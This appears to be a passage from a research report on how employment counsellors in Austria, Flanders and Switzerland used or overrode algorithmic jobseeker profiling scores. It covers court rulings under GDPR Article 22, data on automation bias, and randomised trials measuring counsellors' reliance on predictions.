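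No override counts from the pilot appear to be publicly available. AMS probably had some, since PPC Land reports that offices had a system for monitoring counsellors' changes. But VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, an Austrian news report from 2025, quotes the head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, as saying that in autumn 2020 the service had to delete everything connected with AMAS. The Austrian evidence therefore covers how the right to override was designed and what people expected of it, but not how often counsellors used it.

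The closest thing to such evidence is a remark in a 2019 report by the Austrian Ombudsman Board, quoted by Allhutter and colleagues, that counsellors' assessments of jobseekers were rather more pessimistic than the software's. Defenders of the algorithm took this as a sign of prejudice. Allhutter and colleagues suggest that counsellors may simply have been cautious about people who could become long-term unemployed. Nobody can tell which reading is right without figures, but the remark does show that counsellors and software disagreed in a consistent direction. If counsellors had acted on their pessimism, they would have moved some people from A to B, with more support, and others from B to C, with less.

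### A second opinion that could become the first

AMS called the score a "second opinion". In the 2019 letter, it said the counsellor's task was to compare the score with her own impression of the client, including motivation, informal skills and personal contacts, which the model did not cover. It also claimed, without giving figures, that an algorithm checked and corrected by counsellors would certainly give the best results. The Portuguese results are a reason for caution about that claim, because many of the overrides in that experiment were probably mistakes.

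Allhutter and colleagues doubted that the score would remain a second opinion. They analysed eight key documents written between December 2017 and August 2019, including two papers by Synthesis, a report by the Court of Auditors, a ministry policy paper and AMS's replies to oversight bodies. They did not interview counsellors or jobseekers because it was still unclear how AMS would use the system in practice. Their article is therefore a forecast based on incentives, which the pilot might have confirmed or refuted.

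The forecast starts from a conflict between efficiency and discussion with clients. The Court of Auditors regarded AMAS as a way to increase efficiency, and the ministry expected it to save staff and money. Yet AMS also wanted counsellors to tell each client their group, explain the main factors behind it, discuss it, and give reasons if they overruled it. These duties were added to meetings that were already short, and a counsellor could avoid the hardest one, justifying an override, by accepting the score. She also had little basis for challenging it, because the model's categories were coarse and the screen did not show which predictions were wrong. Allhutter and colleagues cite Poland, where counsellors changed fewer than one profile in a hundred, as a warning. Synthesis itself warned AMS not to let the algorithm become the "first opinion".

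A year later, *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit?* ("An algorithm for unemployment?"; Allhutter and Mager, 2021) made the point more strongly, saying that counsellors were likely to accept the scores uncritically because they had so little time for counselling.

The timing of the phrase "second opinion" adds to the suspicion. The first Synthesis paper, from October 2018, did not discuss how counsellors would use the score. The phrase appeared in a companion paper in May 2019, after politicians and oversight bodies had begun to ask. AMS may still have meant it sincerely, but it also had a legal reason to use it, because presenting AMAS as a support tool kept the system outside the rules on fully automated decisions.

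AMS had one good answer to the argument that counsellors lacked time to examine scores. According to a note on how to explain the system to clients, it planned to send people with low prospects to outside providers, and expected this to free counsellors' time for the middle group and for finding vacancies. The ban came before anyone could find out whether counsellors would keep that time. They could have used it to examine more scores, but if the ministry had taken the savings as staff cuts, they would have had more work and no more time than before.

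The point at which counsellors see the score may matter more than its label. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's statement of facts describes the score as a starting point from which counsellor and client assess the client's prospects together. A counsellor who sees the client's group before the conversation is not giving an independent opinion. AMS could have made the software's opinion the second one by having counsellors record their own assessment before the score appeared. In the 2019 letter, counsellors are asked only to compare the score with their impressions.

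### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law permits them and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

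The right to override matters legally because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The article may apply if a counsellor merely confirms the software's result, but not if she really makes the decision herself.

On 16 August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited AMS from using AMAS as of January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to counsellors. But it argued that the guidelines did not bind AMS in relation to people outside the organisation and that nobody could review whether staff followed them, so some decisions might still be based on the score alone. It also argued that profiling produced new information about people, which a law would have to authorise expressly.

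### Three rulings

The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban on 18 December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement. Because AMS's guidelines, instructions and training left the decision to counsellors, the court held that the article did not apply.

The authority had warned that counsellors would routinely accept the score because AMS had shortened their meetings. The court declined to examine this. It reasoned that the case concerned only whether the processing itself was lawful, which was separate from whether AMS made sure its staff used the tool properly. In effect, the court judged the right to override as AMS had written it down and left its use in practice for another case.

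The European Court of Justice made that position untenable on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated people's credit scores, and banks almost always refused loans to people with poor scores. The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank's action depended decisively on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one party calculate the score and another issue the refusal.

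Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this reasoning to AMAS. It sided with AMS on much of the case, finding that counselling was a service, not an exercise of state power, and that existing law described AMS's tasks clearly enough to justify processing the data. But it annulled the 2020 judgment over Article 22. The counsellor's right to make the final decision did not settle whether Article 22 applied, because the banks in the SCHUFA case had that right too. Instructions and training might show that counsellors did not rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still decide the jobseeker's group.

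The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back because the lower court had not established how counsellors would use AMAS, what other factors they would consider and how much weight they would give those factors. The answer mattered greatly to AMS, because the law governing the service had no provision permitting automated decisions of this kind.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS. According to PPC Land's summary of the judgment, the court found that counsellors' involvement was substantive, not merely formal. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court allowed no further ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

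### The evidence that persuaded the court

The court relied on several features of the planned procedure. A personal interview always came before the assessment. Training taught counsellors to look for things the model left out, such as debts, housing problems, motivation and the details of a person's qualifications. Counsellors could see an explanation of the score, have it checked, and correct it permanently. If a client disagreed with the counsellor's view of their prospects, the counsellor had to document the disagreement, and the client could complain to an ombudsperson. AMS also monitored counsellors' changes so that it could step in if someone routinely accepted scores. A slide in *KI in der Verwaltung* ("AI in public administration", 2025), from the German e-government network NEGZ, also lists this monitoring as a safeguard.

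The data protection authority cited expert reports on automation bias. The court answered that there were "no indications" that counsellors would treat AMAS as decisive despite clear guidelines and controls. But AMAS had never been in compulsory use, and AMS said it had deleted the system's data five years earlier. Any indications that counsellors routinely accepted the scores could hardly have come from anywhere except the pilot.

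The court had to judge a system that the authority had banned in advance. If it had demanded proof of how counsellors behaved in daily use, no service could ever have introduced such a tool. Its conclusion is reasonable as an answer to whether AMS had designed a process in which counsellors could decide, but much weaker as a prediction of what they would have done with a full caseload.

Counsellors in Poland also interviewed each person and could change the result, so a court that looked only at those features would have found that they had real authority too. Training and instructions can clarify what counsellors may do, but they do not give them more time with each person.

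The Austrian design improved on the Polish one in two ways. Monitoring in Poland discouraged overrides, whereas AMS planned to look for counsellors who never made any. Austrian jobseekers, unlike some in Poland, would have been told which group they were in and could have objected. Both features would probably have led to more overrides than in Poland. Objections had limited force, though, because nobody in Austria has a legal right to a particular support plan or programme.

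Monitoring would have been the most valuable safeguard in practice, but managers could not have used a low override rate alone to tell which counsellors were accepting scores unread. If managers had questioned everyone with a low rate, some counsellors would presumably have made a few token overrides to avoid being questioned.

A better test would compare counsellors' judgements before they see the score with their decisions afterwards. Suppose counsellors assess 1,000 jobseekers without the score and put 200 of them in a different group from the software. They then see the scores and override only 20. The override rate is 2%, and the score has changed the outcome for 180 people. In another office, counsellors also assess 1,000 jobseekers but disagree with the software on only 25, and they override 20. The override rate is again 2%, but the score has changed the outcome for only five people.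 The Verwaltungsgerichtshof asked whether the score decided the group, and the answer would be very different in the two offices.

Even the 180 changes would not all be failures of oversight, because a counsellor may have good reason to change her mind when a prediction contradicts her. Repeating the comparison in busy and quiet offices would help to distinguish justified changes from failures of oversight. If counsellors changed their assessments to match the software's more often where caseloads were high, lack of time would be a more likely cause than persuasion. AMS could have run this test during the pilot, when it was already comparing counsellors' assessments with the software's.

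### Why AMAS stayed dead

The 2025 ruling came too late to bring the system back. Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting AMAS's continued use, and PPC Land writes that the pilot went on until the courts had clarified the law. Kopf's account in VOL.AT contradicts both. He explained that the ban covered storing and processing the data as well as using the tool, so in autumn 2020 AMS lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million.

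Kopf also said that AMS would not rebuild the system, because too much time had passed and a service starting today would probably use AI instead of the regressions used at the time. He regarded the ruling as proof that AMS had acted lawfully, and complained that critics had prejudged the system. The court agreed with him on the law, but the critics' prediction about how counsellors would behave remains untested.

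### What the AI Act will require

A successor to AMAS would probably also have to comply with the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law with special duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The Act does not name jobseeker profiling in that category, and it is debatable whether a simple regression counts as AI.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override a result. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital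 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public services and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Neither article mentions caseloads or sets a minimum time for examining a result. The word "support" may matter most for job centres, because a service could hardly claim to support its counsellors' oversight if it gave them no time to question a score.

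## Flanders: scores that counsellors could consult or leave aside

In Austria, the software would have placed each jobseeker in a group, and the courts had to decide how much weight to give a counsellor's right to change it. The Flemish employment service, VDAB, instead gave its counsellors two scores that they could ignore if they distrusted them. One estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work, and the other measures how actively the person is searching. Flemish counsellors had more freedom than their Polish colleagues, but because they could disregard a score without changing it, there are no overrides to count. The evidence therefore comes from interviews and from data on who received help.

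### The chance of work

VDAB's data analytics manager presented both scores at a European meeting in June 2018. The slides, *Next Steps @ VDAB* (Klewais, 2018), use the example of Jan, who wants to work in healthcare. The counsellor's screen shows a 41% chance that he will find work within 140 days, lists his age and level of education as disadvantages, and recommends a training course for care assistants. Another screen separates the jobseekers who deserve a counsellor's full attention from those who need less.

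The slides list the data available for the prediction, including earlier unemployment, work history, studies, languages, driving licence, desired jobs and region, and a log of the vacancies a person has looked at online. France's social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, visited VDAB in late 2022 and described the model in *Belgian Flanders* (2024). By then, VDAB was checking career histories against the declarations that employers file when someone starts or leaves a job. It also updated the estimate continuously as people used MijnLoopbaan ("My Career"), their personal page on the VDAB website. The Flemish score therefore does not go out of date the way Portugal's did.

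The 2018 list also includes sex and nationality. But Delobelle, Scott and colleagues report in *Time to Question if We Should* that the Flemish system leaves out sensitive information such as citizenship, although language skills can act as a substitute for it. The slides may list the data VDAB held, including some that the final model did not use.

The model made many mistakes that counsellors could find. Struyven (2020), in *The profiling system of the PES in Flanders using artificial intelligence*, tested the January 2018 version on the 288,765 people who registered in 2016. The test counted a prediction as correct if it matched whether the person found work within six months that lasted at least 28 days. It compared three ways of labelling 33.8% of jobseekers as high-risk.

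| | Random choice | Everyone with low skills | Model score below 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 50.2% | 58.0% | 66.0% |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk, among people of Belgian origin who found work | 34.0% | 23.2% | 14.8% |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk, among people of foreign origin who found work | 34.1% | 42.9% | 38.9% |

These figures imply that, out of 1,000 new jobseekers, the model would label 338 high-risk, of whom about 246 would fail to find work within six months and 92 would find it. About 248 jobseekers not labelled high-risk would also fail to find work in that time. The model would therefore miss about half of those who stayed unemployed, and a counsellor who could recognise even some of them would improve on it.

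Compared with the low-skills rule, the model improved overall accuracy more for people of foreign origin (from 51.5% to 66.0%) than for people of Belgian origin (from 59.4% to 65.4%). But among jobseekers who found work, the share wrongly labelled high-risk fell much more for those of Belgian origin, which left those of foreign origin 2.6 times as likely to be mislabelled in this way. A counsellor might notice such mistakes or have equally low expectations of these jobseekers. Because counsellors did not have to record when they disagreed with a score, nobody can check which happened more often.

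### The activity score

The activity score uses data on what jobseekers do online. According to the Eticas Foundation, which relies on an earlier account by AlgorithmWatch, VDAB tracks motivation through a person's activity, response to messages and use of the service. The 2018 slides combine this score with the chance of finding work and suggest a different approach for each of four kinds of jobseeker.

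| | Not active | Active |
|---|---|---|
| High chance of work | Engage the person digitally | No specific action |
| Low chance of work | Active and consistent counselling | Check whether the person gets the right service |

The two scores in the grid are not independent. The model for the chance of work also uses online activity, so someone who rarely uses the website may score badly on both for the same reason. A counsellor who treats the scores as separate warnings counts that reason twice.

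A Belgian state reform had given VDAB the power to monitor and sanction jobseekers as well as help them, so it also had a reason to look for people who were not searching for work. The slides describe another tool, "proactive profiling", which combines the predicted risk of suspension, rules written by experts and a measure of how unusual a jobseeker's behaviour is into a total risk score for the counsellor. Online activity could therefore be a reason to offer someone help or to question whether they were looking for work.

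### How the scores reached the telephone line

Most people register with VDAB online. Counsellors on its telephone service line then decide who can search alone and who needs a personal counsellor. Computable, a Belgian technology magazine, described the model as a way for VDAB to estimate whom to help first. IGAS reports that the service line first called the jobseekers with the lowest chance of work, to complete their files and send jobseekers who needed it to a local centre. It called the others within six weeks.

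A counsellor could disregard a low score during a call, but the score had already moved that jobseeker up the queue. Someone with a misleadingly high score might wait weeks to speak to a counsellor who could spot the problem.

VDAB later shortened the waiting times. VIONA's *De impact van de versnelde inzet op digitalisering van bemiddeling bij VDAB* (2023), a study of VDAB's digital services that the Flemish government commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte, reports that new jobseekers have to phone the service line within eight days. If they have not phoned after 15 days, the service line calls them before day 28. In May 2023 VDAB moved the whole timetable forward by three weeks, so the order of calls mattered less and new jobseekers had about a week to build up any online activity before the first conversation.

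In that conversation, the counsellor judges whether the jobseeker is "self-reliant". She asks about internet access, digital skills and willingness to use VDAB's tools. She also checks the person's account for a complete profile, a published CV, saved vacancies and finished assignments. VIONA stresses that she should also listen to the person's situation. Someone who gives perfect answers about motivation and digital skills but has mental health problems should still get a personal counsellor.

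Self-reliant jobseekers continue online and get a call every three months, when the counsellor reassesses them. After 112 days of unemployment, a regional team starts to support them in any case, which limits how long a wrong assessment can leave someone without personal help. Other jobseekers see a counsellor at a local centre, where IGAS found an average caseload of about 100. Counsellors in Poland had caseloads more than twice as large.

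### Why there is no override to count

The chance of work appears as a percentage on the counsellor's screen and does not determine the outcome of a call. Suppose the counsellor phones Jan and learns that a hospital has invited him for a trial day. She decides that he can search alone and records him as self-reliant. His score of 41% stays in his file. The record looks the same whether she disagreed with the score, thought it irrelevant or never opened it.

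Flemish counsellors could ignore these scores without formally overriding them, so their override rate would be zero however often they did so. Comparing that rate with Poland's 0.58% would make Flemish counsellors seem more compliant, even though they were less bound by the scores.

Researchers cannot solve the problem by comparing the score with the counsellor's category, because the score estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work and the category records whether they can manage without help. A 61-year-old engineer with a 25% chance of work may use every online tool with ease, while a 22-year-old warehouse worker with a 70% chance may be unable to upload a CV. If the counsellor classes the engineer as self-reliant and the warehouse worker as needing help, both decisions look like departures from the score, although she may think both percentages are correct.

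VDAB could instead hide the score in a random selection of calls to measure whether it changes counsellors' decisions. If counsellors gave 60% of low-scoring jobseekers a personal counsellor when the score was available and 50% when it was hidden, the score would have raised that share by ten percentage points. If there were no difference, records of how often counsellors opened the score would help to show whether they had considered it or never looked at it.

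VDAB's director told IGAS inspectors that jobseekers moved from digital to personal support more often than the reverse. This may be because counsellors found that many people needed more help than first thought. However, the 112-day rule also moves people in this direction without any counsellor changing her mind, so the pattern is weak evidence that counsellors were correcting their first assessments.

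Delobelle and colleagues, who organised a workshop on profiling tools in May 2020, recommend using them for advice rather than decisions and training counsellors to contest their results. The Flemish scores were close to this model. Its disadvantage is that counsellors can contest advice by not following it, and a service that does not record when they do this cannot learn from their objections.

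### What the interviews add

Zwaenepoel, Cortois and Zanoni (2020), in *Eindrapport VDAB* ("Final report VDAB"), studied the service-line counsellors' first experiences with the tools, then called KansOpWerk ("chance of work") and Activiteitsscore. Their qualitative study was suited to finding out how counsellors bring a score into a conversation, but Hasselt University restricts access to the 44-page report. According to the public summary, VDAB wanted the technology to make its core work more efficient and effective. The summary does not cover when counsellors trusted their own impression or how targets and time limits affected them.

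Two of the researchers continued the work in a conference paper, *Changing governmentalities at a public employment service* (Zwaenepoel and Zanoni, 2021), which analysed the two tools using the theory that algorithms govern people through their data rather than as individuals. In *Changing the Activation of At-Risk Jobseekers* (2025), they argue that a dashboard of jobseekers' efforts drew counsellors' attention towards certain data and away from differences such as race and class. In their view, digital illiteracy became the new form of vulnerability: it determined the support jobseekers received and became the main criterion for judging their chance of success.

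This finding comes from interviews, meetings with management and documents, which are good evidence of what counsellors paid attention to. To show that digital skills mattered most, the researchers would also need to compare jobseekers' files with the support they received. VIONA supports part of the claim, because it reports that the service line in practice classes people with little or no digital skill as not self-reliant.

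VIONA suggests another explanation. VDAB had made digital skills an official criterion for self-reliance, so counsellors who asked about them may have been following instructions rather than the dashboard. Comparing decisions before and after the dashboard's introduction would help separate the two explanations, as long as VDAB did not change its instructions at the same time.

Being labelled digitally illiterate could help a jobseeker, because it could lead to an appointment with a personal counsellor. Jobseekers were more likely to lose out if they used the website well but had problems that their clicks did not reveal. VIONA reports that trade unions worried about this kind of mistake. The unions regularly helped "self-reliant" members who struggled with VDAB's tools, so they suspected that the service line classed people as self-reliant too quickly. The unions would mostly meet people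 who had run into trouble, so their experience shows that such cases existed but not how common they were.

### What clicks leave out

A jobseeker who visits restaurants in person, phones former colleagues and asks relatives about vacancies may leave almost no trace on VDAB's website. An activity score based on clicks would rank this person below someone who scrolls through vacancies every evening without applying for any. The counsellor can correct this by asking the first person what they have been doing, but only if she does not assume the score is right.

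This could affect many people. VIONA cites a 2022 King Baudouin Foundation report in which 54% of Belgian jobseekers had weak digital skills and 15% had no email address. Some of them might search hard online anyway, and some people with good digital skills prefer to search offline, so the figures do not measure how often the score was wrong.

Unions began criticising the tool before much was known about its effects. When VDAB announced an experiment with online data, The Brussels Times' *Flemish employment office decides to monitor jobseekers surfing habits* quoted Caroline Copers, a leader of the General Federation of Belgian Labour, who warned of a "big-brother" feeling. VDAB answered that the screening would be only one part of its work with a jobseeker. According to the Eticas Foundation, Copers also argued that people who most needed help would be at a disadvantage because they used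 computers less. Zwaenepoel and Zanoni's later finding only partly confirms this prediction. Counsellors did focus on digital skills, but people without them could get more personal support as a result.

Jobseekers could also easily raise some of the measures that counsellors check. Saving a vacancy takes one click and does not oblige anyone to apply. A jobseeker who expects a call could save ten vacancies that morning and look more active than someone who spent the week visiting employers. No one appears to have published a count of how many people did this, or a test of how far it would raise the score.

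Someone who saves extra vacancies before a call may be honestly following instructions, because VDAB sends jobseekers automatic assignments and expects them to use their accounts. But the extra clicks would still weaken the predictions. The model is trained on past jobseekers, some of whom clicked because they were keen to find a job. If future jobseekers click because they know a counsellor will check, the same activity will be a weaker sign of their prospects.

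Counsellors in Poland could steer the answers they entered, but in Flanders jobseekers produce the online data, so they have more opportunity than counsellors to influence a score. Counsellors can still affect it indirectly by telling jobseekers to complete a profile or showing them how to use the website.

Misjudging someone's job search can harm them, because VDAB also checks whether people on benefits are looking for work. IGAS reports that sanctions affect almost 10% of benefit recipients each year. It does not attribute these sanctions to the activity score, and a counsellor has to look at the case before one is imposed. But a jobseeker who searches offline and has a low score may first have to prove to the counsellor that she has been searching.

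### Three routes into job-search counselling

*Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) uses Flemish data to examine who ended up in a programme, which the interviews cannot show. Its replication files cover 2020 to 2023. The study compares people selected for job-search counselling by the algorithm, people selected by counsellors and people who chose it themselves.

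The algorithm assigned only a small fraction of the sample. Ernst and colleagues also conclude that counsellors appear to have valuable information, which the risk score does not capture, about jobseekers' prospects of finding work.

The score may have had more influence than the small fraction suggests, because only the algorithm's direct assignments are easy to count. A counsellor might see a very low chance of work on her screen and send the person to counselling for that reason, but the records would show this as the counsellor's choice.

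#### How outcomes can reveal private information

Researchers can look for private information by comparing people with the same score. If the score contained everything the counsellor knew, the people she selected should have the same prospects as those she did not select. If the selected people would have had more trouble finding work without counselling, she must have noticed something that the score left out.

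The difficulty is that counselling may itself change the outcome. For people with the same score, the observed gap is:

observed gap = difference in prospects without counselling + effect of counselling

In an invented example, 30% of the people a counsellor selects find work within six months, compared with 40% of those not selected. How to interpret this observed 10-point gap depends on the effect of counselling.

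| Effect of counselling on those selected | Their chance of work without it | Gap due to the counsellor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance by 5 points | 25% | −15 points |
| No effect | 30% | −10 points |
| Lowers the chance by 10 points | 40% | None |

If counselling helps people, the simple comparison underestimates how much the counsellor knew. The conclusion could be wrong only if counselling delays work, for example because people apply for fewer jobs while they attend sessions. If selected people had instead found work more often, the result would be harder to interpret, because counselling might have helped them or the counsellor might have picked those who were about to find a job anyway.

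Comparing people who entered counselling by different routes can avoid part of this problem. People selected by the algorithm and people selected by a counsellor all receive counselling, so its effect cancels out if it is the same for both groups. Any remaining difference between people with equal scores would then reflect what the counsellor knew.

That condition may not hold, because a counsellor may choose people she thinks will benefit more than average. The small number of algorithmic assignments also makes such a comparison imprecise. If 40 of 100 people selected by the algorithm found work, the 95% margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points either way. People who chose counselling themselves are a poor substitute comparison group, because they may be more motivated than others with the same score, and they know things about themselves that VDAB does not.

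A score calculated at registration also goes out of date, as in Portugal, so researchers would have to use the score as it stood when the counsellor made her decision to test her judgement fairly. With an older score, some of what looked like her private information would only reflect the time that had passed since the score was calculated.

Despite these reservations, the conclusion is plausible. In the 2016 data, the model missed about half of those who stayed unemployed for six months, so a counsellor could add useful information without remarkable insight. Health is an obvious candidate because it often comes up in conversation but is not among the inputs that Klewais and Struyven list.

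#### Knowing someone's prospects and choosing well

A counsellor can know more about jobseekers' prospects than the score shows and still make a poor decision. If she knows that two people with the same score have different chances of finding work, she could send the one with poorer prospects to counselling, or she could choose the one who will soon find work, as some Polish offices did to improve their results. Both choices are wrong if someone else would benefit more.

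The Flemish result is compatible with the Portuguese experiment, in which most overrides of high-risk results were probably mistakes. Those overrides were yes-or-no corrections of the model, so a counsellor's hunch had to be right more than half the time to reduce errors. A weaker hunch can still help a counsellor choose between people with similar scores. If one of them mentions a serious health problem, the counsellor has a reason to help that person first without disputing either score.

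### From the conversation to the programme

Zwaenepoel and Zanoni use interviews to explain what counsellors paid attention to when they judged a jobseeker, while Ernst and colleagues use assignment data to examine who was selected for counselling. Neither study follows the same jobseeker from the call to the outcome, so we can only guess whether counsellors heard something important on the phone, set the score aside and chose better candidates for the programme.

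The two conclusions also seem to conflict, because one is that counsellors know things the score doesn't capture, and the other suggests that a dashboard narrowed their attention to digital skills. Both can be true, since the dashboard showed job-search activity, while Ernst and colleagues compared counsellors' choices with the risk of long-term unemployment. A counsellor could give too much weight to clicks and still learn enough from a conversation to improve on that risk score.

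A counsellor's private information might even include a jobseeker's digital skills. The model records what people do on the website but not why, so inactivity could mean that a person cannot use the site, is ill or searches elsewhere. A counsellor can ask the person for the reason. Linking notes from the calls to scores, assignments and later employment would show whether the answers improved counsellors' choices, and whether they did so equally for jobseekers of Belgian and foreign origin.

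### The scores in 2025 and 2026

VDAB was still using the predicted chance of work in October 2025. In slides for its partner organisations, VDAB (2025) put 54% of jobseekers at a long distance from the labour market. These people had less than a 35% chance of work within six months, health or welfare problems that needed attention first, or both. Another 28% were at an average distance. About four in ten of this group were in training or a preparatory programme, and VDAB estimated the others' chance of work at 35% to 50%.

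These categories combine the score with other knowledge about the person. An undated news report, Belga News Agency's *Less than one-fifth of Flemish unemployed have a good chance of finding work quickly*, confirms that VDAB used counsellors' evaluations alongside the model in a similar count of 213,429 people. Under the definitions in the 2025 slides, someone with a 60% chance of work and a serious health problem can belong in the long-distance group without anyone having to override the score. A chance below 35% is enough on its own to put a person in that group.

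The categories describe the people on VDAB's register but do not show how often counsellors consult the score during a call. It is unclear whether the separate activity score still appears on counsellors' screens.

VDAB lets the organisations that support jobseekers on its behalf use their own judgement, as experts, to decide whether continued support still improves a person's chance of work (VDAB, 2026). In a January 2026 brochure for these partners, it says it wants them to get people into work within six months, partly because the law on unemployment benefits is changing. A partner that ends support early has to give VDAB clear reasons, which will help whoever takes over the case.

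## Switzerland: two experiments on whether counsellors act on predictions

Two trials in Switzerland used random assignment to test whether seeing a prediction changes what counsellors do. In 2005, counsellors in five regions could look up a prediction of which programme would suit each client best. In 2013 and 2014, counsellors in the canton of Fribourg saw a prediction of how long a jobseeker would stay unemployed. In both trials, counsellors were free to ignore the prediction. VDAB could also use random assignment to test this.

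### The 2005 trial: suggestions that counsellors could look up

Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, report on a pilot that the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) started because earlier research suggested that Swiss counsellors chose programmes no better than a random draw would have. The system, Statistically Assisted Programme Selection, did not estimate how hard a jobseeker would find it to get work, as most profiling scores do. It compared six to eight options for each person and recommended the one with the best expected result:

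r* = the option r with the highest E[Yʳ | X]

Yʳ is the number of months the person would spend in stable jobs over the next year after starting option r, and X is the person's characteristics. A job counted as stable if it lasted at least three months. One option was to assign no programme for the time being. In the article's example, a jobseeker could expect 6.7 months of work with no programme, 6.1 after a computer course and 2.7 after a job-search course. The screen marked the statistically best options in green, which here were no programme and the computer course.

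The researchers drew lots among the regular counsellors in each office to decide who could look up predictions. Of those who had clients during the trial, 142 could and 132 could not. The researchers randomised counsellors rather than jobseekers because a counsellor who saw predictions for some clients might apply them to others. They also left out counsellors who had already refused to take part, so the remaining staff were probably more willing than average.

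After a one-hour introduction, counsellors could look up their clients' predictions online, and the database recorded every visit. They viewed predictions for only 37% of the jobseekers in the treatment group. Twenty-one counsellors (15%) never looked at any, and in Geneva hardly anyone did. Use also declined during the trial.

The predictions had no measurable effect on the choice of programme. Outside Geneva, counsellors with access chose the top suggestion for 12% of jobseekers within 90 days. The researchers also calculated predictions for the control group but did not show them to the counsellors, who chose the top suggestion equally often. When any of the statistically best options counted as a match, the rate was 29% in both groups.

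Counsellors who saw the top suggestions departed from 88% of them, but counsellors in the control group, who never saw the suggestions, departed from them just as often. A count of departures therefore shows little about resistance to advice unless researchers also know what counsellors would have done without it.

Low use alone does not explain the result. If looking at a prediction had made counsellors ten percentage points more likely to choose the top suggestion, the treatment group's rate would have been nearly 16%. Behncke and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate the effect of looking and found no clear change in programme choice or employment.

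### Why counsellors ignored the suggestions

Behncke and colleagues rule out the explanation that counsellors were already making the choices the system recommended, because the control group's choices were very different from the recommendations. They suggest instead that counsellors trusted their own experience more, or did not want to help a tool that might later restrict their freedom. The trial cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

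Counsellors may also have had goals other than the employment outcomes the system predicted. In a survey cited in the article, about 40% of Swiss counsellors said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the clients' personal situation. Another 35% named long-term reintegration, and 25% named a rapid return to work. A counsellor who places an isolated man in an employment programme to give him a daily routine has little reason to change that decision when the system predicts it will lead to fewer months of work.

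Behncke and colleagues conclude that giving counsellors full discretion is unlikely to work, at least in a pilot, and suggest incentives such as bonuses for counsellors who follow the recommendations. Bonuses could help researchers test whether the recommended programmes get more people into work. But they would make it harder to study counsellors' judgement, because a counsellor paid to follow a recommendation has a reason not to object when it is wrong.

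### Fribourg: a forecast before the prediction

Arni and Schiprowski evaluated the second trial for SECO in *Die Rolle von Erwartungshaltungen in der Stellensuche und der RAV-Beratung* ("The role of expectations in job search and employment-office counselling", 2015). The tool was called the Jobchancen-Barometer ("job prospects barometer"). During or after the first full meeting, the counsellor answered questions about the jobseeker's motivation, self-confidence, pay expectations and applications. She also forecast how long the person would be unemployed. The software combined her answers with office records to make its own prediction.

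The counsellor then saw the prediction in days next to her own forecast, with a dial showing the risk of long unemployment, in half of the cases and no prediction in the rest. According to the trial's registry entry, Arni (2026), *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers*, the software randomly assigned each jobseeker to one of these groups as the counsellor used the tool. Each counsellor therefore had clients in both groups, so differences between counsellors could not explain the results.

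The main analysis, *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026), covers 86 counsellors and 3,183 jobseekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. Counsellors saw a prediction for 1,572 of these jobseekers and none for the other 1,611. Predictions had been available since May 2013, but many counsellors did not fill in the form at first. Participation settled at about 90% after a training session in September.

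The predictions were very poor. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while counsellors' own forecasts explained 3.3%. About 90% of the jobseekers in the data were still unemployed when the model was built, so the researchers had to estimate how long their unemployment would last based on similar people in the past. This made the predictions less accurate.

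In about 60% of cases, the prediction would have moved the counsellor's forecast in the right direction. Arni and Körtner take this as a sign that the algorithm added information, but it is weak evidence. If the forecast, the prediction and the actual duration were unrelated numbers drawn from the same distribution, the prediction would still point in the right direction 67% of the time. It would point the wrong way only when the forecast lay between the other two numbers, which would happen a third of the time.

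Counsellors nevertheless rated 66% of the predictions they saw during the whole pilot as realistic. They did not yet know how long the person would stay unemployed, so they could judge only whether the number seemed plausible. A counsellor can easily find a prediction of 150 days plausible even if the model can barely tell short spells of unemployment from long ones.

Counsellors also influenced the predictions through their answers. When Arni and Schiprowski ranked characteristics by how closely they were related to the predictions, the counsellor's ratings of the jobseeker's motivation and self-confidence came first and second. In the ranking for actual durations, the same ratings came 14th and 31st. The "second opinion" therefore depended heavily on the counsellor's first impressions, and she could have steered it by changing her ratings. But Arni and Schiprowski found that, with few exceptions,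 counsellors answered the questions seriously.

### Measuring weight on advice

Researchers can measure how far someone follows a prediction by asking for a forecast before and after they see it. The weight on advice is the share of the gap between the first forecast and the prediction that the person closes:

weight on advice = (second forecast − first forecast) / (prediction − first forecast)

Suppose a counsellor first expects a jobseeker to be unemployed for 120 days. The algorithm predicts 200 days, and she changes her forecast to 140. She has moved 20 of the 80 days towards the prediction, so the weight is 20/80 = 0.25. The weight is 0 if she ignores the prediction, 1 if she adopts it, and negative if she moves away from it. It is undefined if the prediction equals her first forecast.

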